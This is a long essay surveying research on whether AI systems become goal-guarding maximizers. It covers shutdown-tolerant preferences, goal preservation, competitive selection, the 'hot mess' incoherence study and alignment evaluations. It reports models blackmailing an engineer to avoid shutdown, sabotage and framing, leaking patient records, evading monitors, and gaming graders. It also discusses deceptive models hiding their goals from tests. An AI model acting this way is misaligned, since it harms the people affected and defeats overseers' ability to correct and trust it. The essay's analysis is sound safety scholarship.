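The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised the more basic problem that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For the agent that spent $99 on circular trades, we can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it makes those 99 trades and 0 to every other history. The agent then got the best possible result. A robot that twitches forever is also a perfect maximizer in this sense.

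We can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximize expected utility until we know what its utility depends on. If it depends only on how many paperclips or dollars there are, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies. But it can also depend on how the agent acts. A trading AI could value profit and also value never forging a document, so strongly that no profit it could realistically make would outweigh one forgery. No money pump would work on it, yet it would pass up profits that required forgery.

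In a published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks Yudkowsky about a similar case, an agent that turns down money for the sake of honor. Yudkowsky says one possibility is that an observer could see the agent's honor as a means to some outcome. Ngo answers that people don't seem to experience their instinct against killing as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replies that people are just bad at noticing this structure in themselves.

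That reply makes the theory hard to test, because we could interpret any restraint as part of a plan that the agent isn't aware of. A better defense is that companies want AIs that change the world in particular ways, such as by curing diseases or winning customers, so they will train AIs to care about outcomes. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what people will build, and it no longer relies on the money pump.

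### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to a habit in AI safety writing. For about fifteen years, people in the field have cited theorems that supposedly show that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a strategy that is worse than another it could have followed. Thornley says there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions with maximization, but it doesn't tell us what happens to an agent that violates them. Only the money pumps do that, and *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that they depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. (One commenter replied that the theorems are real and do concern coherent agents, so the dispute is partly about a name.)

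Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a violinist with a law degree can't decide between a job in an orchestra for $50,000 and a job in a law firm. She isn't indifferent, because an extra $1,000 from the orchestra wouldn't settle the matter, so her preferences are incomplete. She has the orchestra job and agrees to swap it for the law job, since she has no preference against doing so. Then someone offers her the orchestra job at $49,000. She has no preference against that either, so she swaps again and ends up $1,000 worse off.

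She can avoid the loss by never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the orchestra at $50,000, so she refuses it at $49,000 and stays at the law firm. This rule never makes her act against her preferences, because she had no preference between the law firm and the lower-paid orchestra job. She still has the gap, but nobody can use it to take her money.

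*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* gives reason to be less optimistic about such agents. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the orchestra contract and which the law contract, and someone adds $100 to the left one. The left envelope seems better, because it offers the same chance of each contract and more money. But however the coin fell, the violinist won't think the contract on the right is worse than the contract on the left plus $100. So under what the paper calls the Never Worse Principle, she shouldn't prefer the left envelope. The paper argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle, which would expose the agents to a more serious money pump than the one for completeness. An agent could presumably give up the principle and take the left envelope, but the case shows that gaps cause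 more problems than Thornley's rule suggests.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought completeness was quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacks it.

### Using the gap to allow shutdown

Thornley proposes an AI of this kind that has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. Suppose a robot makes paperclips and its owner may stop it after one day. The robot could block the stop button, but this would take a little time away from its work.

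| | Clips if it stops after one day | Clips if it runs for two days | Chance that it stops after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 12 | 50% |
| Block the button | 4 | 11 | 1% |

An ordinary maximizer expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5 clips if it leaves the button alone and 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 11 = 10.93 if it blocks the button, so it blocks the button. Thornley's robot ignores the probabilities in the last column. It compares 5 with 4 and 12 with 11, and leaves the button alone because that yields more clips for either length of run. It can still be good at its job, since it always prefers more clips to fewer over the same period.

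However, the robot has no incentive to keep the button working. If the button's cable contained enough wire for a couple of extra paperclips, blocking the button might yield 6 and 13 clips, and the robot would pull out the cable. The designers would have to make sure that tampering with the button always reduced the number of clips the robot could make.

Critics also doubt that the gaps would last. An agent that follows Thornley's rule has to remember what it turned down, and after enough choices it may look as if it had filled the gaps. Suppose the robot once turned down a one-day run with 5 clips in favor of a two-day run. From then on it will refuse any one-day run with fewer than 5 clips. With a different history it might refuse two-day runs instead. But avoiding exploitation doesn't require it to favor longer runs over shorter ones, so the money pump gives it no reason to become an agent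 that resists shutdown. The greater difficulty may be practical, because developers would have to install these gaps deliberately and nothing in ordinary training favors them.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

The second reason to expect fixed goals, which doesn't depend on traders, is that in Omohundro and Bostrom's view an agent judges each of its actions, including changes to itself, by its present final goal. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips a day and expects to run for 100 days. At the end of the first day, someone offers it an update that would make it want to bake cakes instead. It will make 10 paperclips in total if it accepts and 1,000 if it refuses. Even if the AI knew that it would be perfectly content as a baker, it would refuse, because it judges the update by the number of paperclips.

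In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls this the finality argument and gives a second version of it, in which only a higher goal could justify changing a goal, and no goal is higher than the final one. He notes that the argument gives reason for hope as well as fear, because an AI that really wanted to serve humanity would keep that goal just as a paperclip maximizer would keep its own.

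The argument is a problem for open-ended AI because it applies wherever the goal came from. An AI may have gone through a dozen aims in its first year, in the way Weinbaum and Veitas describe, without caring about the change. But if the thirteenth is a goal about the distant future, and the AI can now foresee how further development would affect that goal, it has a reason to avoid development that would change it. The goal would become fixed without anyone having designed it that way, and people might not like it.

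An agent might still have a reason to give up its goal if doing so would serve that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI could change its utility function to get better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a factory containing 100 paperclips unless the AI hands over 40. An AI that cares only about paperclips will hand them over, since keeping 60 is better than keeping none. If it could visibly make itself into an AI that would rather lose everything than give in to a threat, a sensible blackmailer wouldn't threaten it, and the AI would keep all 100. This only works if others can see at least part of its utility function. So even a paperclip maximizer might not remain one, although its new goal would be no more likely to suit people.

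### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument has to rely on means-rationality alone, since he thinks an intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.

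Suppose a robot wants to plant 100 trees by Friday. It plants 20 on Monday, which is all it can do that day, and drops the goal that night. It plants nothing on Tuesday, but by then it no longer has the goal. If being irrational means failing to pursue a goal you have, the robot doesn't seem to be irrational on any day.

Southan and colleagues argue that the robot was not irrational to drop its goal on Monday night, even though it still wanted 100 trees and knew that dropping the goal would leave it with 20. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need later. But they make an exception when you give up the goal itself, because you will then never fail at a goal you still have. They don't dispute that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

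We can make the disagreement clearer by separating two ways of judging the future. Let U₀ be the robot's utility function now, U_t the one it will have at a later time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. A robot could choose the action with the highest expected value of either sum:

Σ U₀(s_t) or Σ U_t(s_t)

A robot that judges Friday's outcomes by what it wants on Monday guards its goal. A robot that judges them by what it will want on Friday has no reason to do so, and has a strong reason to adopt a very easy goal, such as wanting rocks to exist. With that goal, it wouldn't threaten anyone's trees or plant new ones. A third kind of robot could care only about the present day and be indifferent to what it will want tomorrow.

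People seem to have some goals they wouldn't mind losing and others they would protect. Someone who is hungry wants lunch, but wouldn't usually object to a pill that took away the hunger. A mother who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even though she wouldn't miss the feeling afterward. Southan and colleagues are right that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to be like the mother. But a maximizer is like her by definition, because it always uses one fixed utility function to compare outcomes, including later ones, so the reply to the timing problem is correct for maximizers.

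That leaves the practical question of which kind of goal people will build into AIs. An AI that works on a project for months has to act today for results it will see much later. A goal like hunger seems a poor basis for that, because the AI could satisfy it just as well by getting rid of the goal. It may be possible to design a useful AI that works hard for distant results and doesn't mind if people change its goal, but nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to describe one mathematically.

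### Goals that depend on understanding

Totschnig's own objection is that an agent can't keep its goal separate from what it believes about the world. He first considers two simpler ones. The first is that people sometimes change their final goals, so perhaps a machine could too. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence rather than a flaw. Yudkowsky and Bostrom can answer that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that what seems obstinate to us might be consistency in a machine. Totschnig thinks these answers have some merit, so he doesn't rely on either objection.

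He argues instead that an agent's beliefs determine what its goal means. A superintelligence told to make paperclips might have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one if the universe has no paper left and nobody to use it. If it decided the wire didn't count, it would have a reason to spare some paper and some people. Specifying the alloy and the dimensions wouldn't remove the problem, because even units of measurement depend on theories. Scientists define a meter by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, and the theories behind "light", "vacuum" and "second" might each turn out to be confused. An AI instructed in an earlier century to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to work out what to do instead.

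This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can specify a goal once and know how a superintelligence will interpret it, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to become harmless. An AI could settle the question about paperclips either way, and Totschnig himself says nobody can predict which. It could also settle the question once and then pursue the resulting goal forever.

Totschnig's stronger claim is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal is pointless unless some value justifies it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the will, but Totschnig expects the AI to revise its original goal whichever view is right. He concludes that people needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but can't hope for an obedient superintelligence either.

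Here he moves too quickly from knowing something to caring about it, as Yudkowsky and Soares's titanium-cube maximizer shows. If an AI gave up its goal because the goal conflicted with a value, that value must already have influenced its behavior, and the finality argument would apply to the value.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, sees the same difficulty. She imagines an AI with layered goals that stops making paperclips once there are enough, because it has a higher goal of serving humanity. Such an AI would change its projects freely and would strike most people as fully autonomous, though its top goal never changed. People could perhaps choose that top goal, though Totschnig thinks they can't.

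But she also thinks the finality argument fails for machines anyone could actually build. An agent that never knowingly changes its goal may still do so by accident, because its model of the world is imperfect. If time is short, it could take the first action that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. If the risks are high, it could prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected utility. It might also have to follow rules that override its calculations, such as those of a proposed "ethical governor" that vetoes an autonomous weapon's choice of target when an attack would break the laws of war. Any of these could lead an AI to accept a change to its goal that a perfect maximizer would refuse.

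Dennis is right that the argument doesn't strictly apply to imperfect reasoners. Totschnig's AI could lose its goal by studying philosophy without realizing what that would do to its aims. But an AI that cares about the future has a reason to get better at foreseeing such accidents, and once it could, it would guard whatever goal it had at that point. Its goals might therefore shift for a long time before becoming fixed, and Goertzel's plan to educate an AI would have to succeed before then.

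### What competition would select

The arguments so far concern what a single agent has reason to do, but competition could produce AIs of a certain kind even if no agent had a reason to become one. In 2015, Goertzel argued that competition would favor AIs that aren't attached to their goals. An AI that insists on keeping its goals can build only successors that share them, whereas one without this constraint can build whatever works best. Suppose the first AI can improve by 2% in each generation, because it rejects every design that it can't prove will share its goals, and the second can improve by 10%. After 20 generations, the first would have about 1.5 times its starting capability, and the second about 6.7 times.

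These numbers are only an illustration, and building successors that share one's goal has advantages too. Such successors can trust each other and divide up the work, whereas an AI may have to fight successors with different goals. Proving that a successor shares the goal may also get easier as AIs improve. But if Goertzel is right, AIs that guarded their goals would fall behind, so the incentive to guard a goal wouldn't produce a world full of maximizers.

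Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition among AIs would probably favor selfish ones, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection can act on any things that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, even if they have no genes. AIs fit this description, since developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that do well.

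For example, suppose 99% of companies use an office assistant that checks whether its work will harm anyone outside the company. The other 1% use one that skips this check, and because it is faster, its use grows 10% a month relative to the first. After four years, the careless assistant would have about half the market, even though neither assistant had a goal of spreading and the companies only wanted their paperwork done.

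Goertzel and Hendrycks could both be right. A line of AIs might change its goals in every generation and still take over all the world's computers, if each version was better than the last at acquiring them. The line would seem to be maximizing its own spread, although no AI in it had that goal. *Instrumental succession* describes reproduction as a final goal that all organisms share, but an oak has no goals. Oaks are common because earlier oaks dropped enough acorns to crowd out other plants. AIs that spread this way would be no better for the people they displaced just because their aims were open-ended. So even if Goertzel's claim is true and we need not fear a permanent paperclip goal, we could still lose the planet.

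Miller and colleagues think fierce competition could also lead nearly all AIs to have the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. That would contradict Goertzel's prediction. It would also weaken the orthogonality thesis, since an AI's intelligence would then affect which goal it ended up with. Goertzel hopes intelligence will lead to kindness, but this goal would suit bargaining instead.

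Selection doesn't have to reward harm, however. It rewards whatever helps an AI spread, which at present depends heavily on what people choose to copy. If companies had to pay for the damage their assistants caused, and the payments outweighed the gain in speed, the careful assistant would keep its market. But people, like the fox breeders, would have this control only while they did the selecting, and in Goertzel's scenario the AIs design their own successors.

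### Choosing actions by their consequences

Even without traders or rivals, being highly capable might itself require an AI to be something like a maximizer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) defends this view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it would find them.

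One explanation is imitation. A language model learns to predict what people would write, and can then write it. Byrnes believes that current models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't. The other explanation is consequentialism, meaning that the AI searches for actions that would bring about the outcomes it prefers. He thinks this search turns harmless aims into dangerous ones. For instance, if a programmer rewards an AI for not lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

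Byrnes then argues that imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as our ancestors did without outside help. Byrnes thinks the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would pile up. That requires some test of what works, and after centuries of learning from it, they would keep little of the human decency they started with. He expects developers either to add this kind of learning to language models or to replace them with something that has it. In both cases, he expects a ruthless AI unless someone first discovers how to prevent it.

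Several readers asked why there should be only two explanations. One suggested that models could improve by thinking at length, writing down the best results and training on them, or by working together in large programs that divide up a problem. Byrnes answered that training on imperfect results would make a model more confident in its errors. He also doubted that notes could replace learning. He imagined a series of people who had never heard of linear algebra, each with one hour to work on it and leave notes for the next person. He thinks they would never invent it, because they would run out of time before understanding the notes.

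That comparison is less convincing for an AI that can read a textbook in seconds. Byrnes's low opinion of what language models can discover is also the part of his case that new evidence could most easily undermine. But he would make the same prediction about a language model that went far beyond human knowledge, since he thinks it could do so only by relying on consequentialism.

Humans are harder for Byrnes to explain, because they plan for consequences well enough to have built a civilization, yet most of them aren't ruthless. He replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that programmers don't yet know how to give an AI anything equivalent. He thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for one himself. He therefore accepts that consequentialism doesn't have to lead to ruthlessness, and claims only that nobody currently knows how to build a consequentialist AI that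 isn't ruthless.

One critic doubted even that. The critic argued that people evolved to seem like good allies, and because they are fairly good at detecting pretense, the easiest way to seem like a good ally was to be one. Developers could put similar pressure on AIs, and unlike people judging each other, they can look inside a model and test it in invented situations. Byrnes answered that a clever AI would work out what people were looking for and provide it whenever they might be watching. Training an AI against what developers found inside it might only teach it to hide its thoughts. Another critic expected that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learned, and that its existing values would shape how it interpreted new experiences, as they do in people. He thought this was more likely than not to work, though he was less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes gave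 reasons to think that the pressure to succeed would eventually prevail, but he did not prove that this approach would fail.

Yudkowsky's early writing concentrated on AIs that improve their own code, but deep learning then produced powerful AIs in another way. Ngo had suggested to Yudkowsky that consequentialism might likewise be a sound idea that matters less than expected in the messy path to advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI may well bring another surprise, but that nobody should count on one that happens to solve this particular problem.

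An AI can also choose actions by their consequences without having a fixed goal. A chess program searches for moves that win the current game and ignores the next one. An AI could plan just as hard for today's task and accept a different one tomorrow. The kind of AI Byrnes describes becomes a full maximizer only if the consequences it optimizes for are far enough in the future for the finality argument to apply. AIs that run companies for years would probably meet that condition, while an AI that answers one question at a time might not.

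Byrnes has described two results that would shake his confidence. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI entirely by rewarding it for success, with no human writing to imitate, and it didn't turn out ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model went through so much training by reward that people could no longer read its reasoning in any language, yet it remained decent.

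## Whether current models fail by pursuing goals or by incoherence

Byrnes's prediction is about AIs that don't exist yet, but researchers can already study how current models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level. An incoherent model should make a different mistake on each attempt, and sometimes succeed.

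In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues repeatedly gave language models the same tasks to see whether the models failed by pursuing goals or by incoherence. The researchers were testing co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less as if they had a single goal.

### Splitting an error into two parts

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's average error on a task as follows:

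Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, with both added up over all the questions in a test:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

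For programming tasks, they check whether the model's code passes a series of tests. If it passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Here are three imaginary models, each facing two tests:

| | Passes first test | Passes second test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
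| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Models 1 and 2 fail equally often, but Model 1 always fails the same test, while Model 2's failures are unpredictable. Model 3 fails only a fifth as often as Model 2. Its variance is also lower, but its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias is lower by an even larger factor. On this measure, the error-incoherence for a single test always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves at the test looks more incoherent until it is perfect. We can use a high error-incoherence score to infer what kind of errors remain, but not how many.

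### What the experiments found

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. The tests included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and 500 programming problems from SWE-bench. The models also answered questions about topics such as survival and changes to their training. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, the team also varied the worked examples given before each question.

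The clearest result was that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer on average. Errors were also less consistent on programming problems that took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time the team repeated a question about being disconnected.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The team therefore also compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

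The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

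The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and, as *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out, the coherence rankings "differed wildly" between raters.

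Hägele and colleagues conclude that when future AIs fail, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal the AIs were not trained to pursue. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, an AI that lacks a fixed goal because it is incoherent would be less likely to plan a takeover, but it could still kill people.

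Combining several attempts can reduce such accidents. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If Model 2 could average five attempts, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and its error from 0.5 to 0.3. But averaging requires repeated attempts, and an AI in a power plant can't retry an action that melts down the reactor.

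### Whether inconsistent answers reveal anything about goals

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the smallest networks in the optimizer experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the route to it, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The formula still counts these misses as bias, which the paper treats as the counterpart of pursuing a wrong goal. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the science and programming tests, where a wrong answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge or ability rather than a wrong goal. The questions about survival are closer to the subject, but they test only a model's answers about what it would do.

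RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it almost never makes a mistake. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that this would still be a much better position, because when such a model did pursue the wrong goal, it wouldn't pursue the same one in every run. That is reassuring about plots that require many copies of a model to cooperate, but less so about harm that one copy could do alone.

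The same author argued that a deceptive model, one that hides its goals, fits the framework well because it consistently produces an outcome people don't want, which counts as bias. But as RobertM pointed out to another reader, such a model could look friendly, if incoherent, for as long as anyone was measuring it. RobertM's argument seems stronger, because bias is the distance from the right answer, and a model that gives the right answer whenever people test it shows none.

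The measure also compares separate runs, while a catastrophe could happen within one. Suppose an AI decides at random each morning whether to rob a bank or water the garden, then spends the day doing it well. Its choices vary widely from day to day, but it has a clear plan on the days when it robs banks. Another of the paper's authors agreed that the group hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with each other, and said that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

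RobertM also disputes how the original paper presented its experiments. He complains that it emphasized the cases where larger models were less consistent, although most of the evidence pointed the other way or showed no change. The author who defended the paper replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the optimizer experiment and the survey, clearly supported the link with size. But only the third kind measures the errors of actual language models. The revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems fair.

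The result about length is more robust, but it may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. For example, a detective who thinks about a case for five minutes might suspect only the butler, but after a week could build a case against any of the guests. If so, any reasoner would make more varied errors on longer attempts.

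The best argument for taking the study seriously came from a reader who defended it against RobertM. Many people who fear a catastrophe think that training makes AIs good at achieving goals in general before it gives them the right goals. Such an AI would know how to get what it wanted, so in unfamiliar situations it should fail competently and consistently, as the CoinRun agent did. Scattered failures would be some evidence against this fear. The defender thought they were extremely weak evidence about much more capable AIs, and tests with known right answers seem unlikely to provide stronger evidence.

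### Staying on task for longer

Another reader of RobertM's post found it absurd that agents might be getting less coherent while the whole industry was trying to make them work coherently for longer. The evaluation organization METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

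Both findings can be true. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. With a one-hour horizon, its chance of failing in any given hour is 50%, and with a 40-hour horizon, it is about 1.7%. Failures are then about 29 times rarer, but the remaining ones could still be completely inconsistent. The paper's author made the same distinction in reply to RobertM. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but they don't try to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance.

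The growth in time horizons weakens the hope that incoherence will keep AIs from carrying out long plans. An agent that can spend a day building a program its users want could probably spend as long building one they don't want. But people chose the goals of METR's tasks, so success at them doesn't show that a model has lasting goals of its own.

Models also do worse when success is harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which agents' scores dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of with automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well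 than people did. A plan to take over the world would require a lot of this kind of judgment, but nobody knows how long the gap will last.

### Preferences that fit together

Some evidence suggests that models become more coherent as they grow. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a list of 500 outcomes and presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain all the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they represented each outcome by an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

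P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a predicted probability that the model chooses A. The probability is 50% when the gap is zero and about 84% when the expression in brackets equals 1.

Larger models' answers fit such utilities better. They were also less likely to contain the cycles that make a money pump possible, which appeared less than 1% of the time in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer more freely, the largest ones chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Nobody had intended some of the preferences, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

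This doesn't necessarily contradict the hot mess theory, because the two studies measure different things. If a model chooses A 84% of the time, it will choose B in about five of 30 attempts. Hägele and colleagues would count the differing answers as variance, while Mazeika and colleagues would infer a clear preference for A.

A more serious doubt is whether the answers express preferences at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to survey questions about values can change considerably with how the question is presented. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options, which removes one such effect, but other changes in presentation could matter too. A model that has to answer A or B also can't indicate that it has no preference.

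Even perfectly consistent answers about preferences might only show that a large model is good at playing a consistent character. A novelist can say which of any two outcomes her villain would prefer without wanting either. Researchers have to observe a model performing tasks to find out whether its preferences influence what it does.

### When a failure has a motive

In a 2025 test, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning that often comes before blackmail. The model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do so after being shut down, so it decides to use the affair as leverage. This is the same reasoning as in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and the model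 followed it without being asked to resist.

The goal came from the model's instructions, though, and it would presumably have had a different one in the next conversation. A model can therefore reason like a maximizer for an afternoon without having any fixed goal of its own. (In other experiments, models have also acted to protect their current values from retraining, which suggests that some of their aims last longer than a conversation.)

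This kind of failure can also look incoherent. Across three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. If the rate were the same in every scenario, the formula for pass-or-fail tests would give an error of 0.22, of which 0.17 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, would then be 78%. By that measure the model's failures would be mostly incoherent, though someone who received a carefully reasoned blackmail letter wouldn't think of it as an accident.

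The scenarios are artificial, and the model has a strong goal and an obvious opportunity to cheat. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary situations in which nobody asks for anything harmful. In one, an AI summarizes patient records for an overwhelmed hospital, and a doctor wants the next summary quickly. The harmful response is to send the records to an outside service to save time. The study tested 21 AI agents and found that such misbehavior was common.

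They also found that how often a model misbehaved depended little on the settings that control how it picks its words, but a lot on the character it was supposed to play and on whether the situation seemed real. This suggests that a model may behave fairly predictably in each kind of situation but have different aims in different ones, a possibility that neither the maximizer nor the hot mess quite captures. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested was similar in one respect, because it usually broke or kept its promise depending on what it believed the grader would reward.

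*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for people to lose control of an AI: misaligned motives, the ability to do harm and the ability to escape monitoring. Huang and colleagues measured all three with 29 sets of tasks and multiplied the results, so a low score on any one makes the overall score low. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would give 0.2, and reducing the motive score from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower this to 0.04.

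The motive score covers five tendencies:

- Curiosity, which here means exploring beyond the assigned task or what the model has permission to do.
- Self-preservation, or protecting its own continued operation in order to complete its objective.
- Power-seeking, which means gaining and keeping power in ways its designers didn't intend, as a means to its assigned objective.
- Favoring the interests of AI over those of people.
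- Sycophancy, or seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.

The second and third are close to Omohundro's drives, because they serve a goal that someone assigned. Curiosity here is narrower than the curiosity Musk wants, since it counts only exploration that goes too far. A high score would show that a model crosses boundaries to explore, but not that rewarding an AI for learning causes this.

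To test whether the overall score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A model counted as failing only if it achieved a harmful objective and another model monitoring it didn't notice. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but for individual scenarios it was 0.57. Ability alone didn't explain the differences in failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on the ability tests, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in how well the two evaded monitoring.

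This correlation is evidence that some models are reliably more dangerous than others, which we wouldn't expect if their failures were pure accidents. But the score multiplies motives by two other factors, so we can't tell from the correlation how much the motives matter. The simulations also combined the same tendencies that the score measures, so their results were likely to agree with the score to some extent.

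Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the models more capable but raised their scores for misaligned motives. Hägele and colleagues found that models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer. Both findings could be true of the same model, because longer reasoning could lead it to a wider variety of conclusions, including more harmful ones. That possibility gives developers little reason to expect incoherence to protect people.

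### Whether training installs a stable character

If a model's aims depend on the situation, training might give it a character that stays the same across situations. Kutasov and colleagues think earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when a model could act by itself in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from text written by people, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

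Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. The model trained on it also behaved better on a broader set of tests.

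The broader tests matter because a model can learn to pass one test without behaving better in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though few of the stories resembled the test, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behavior could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended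 character they had been trained on first.

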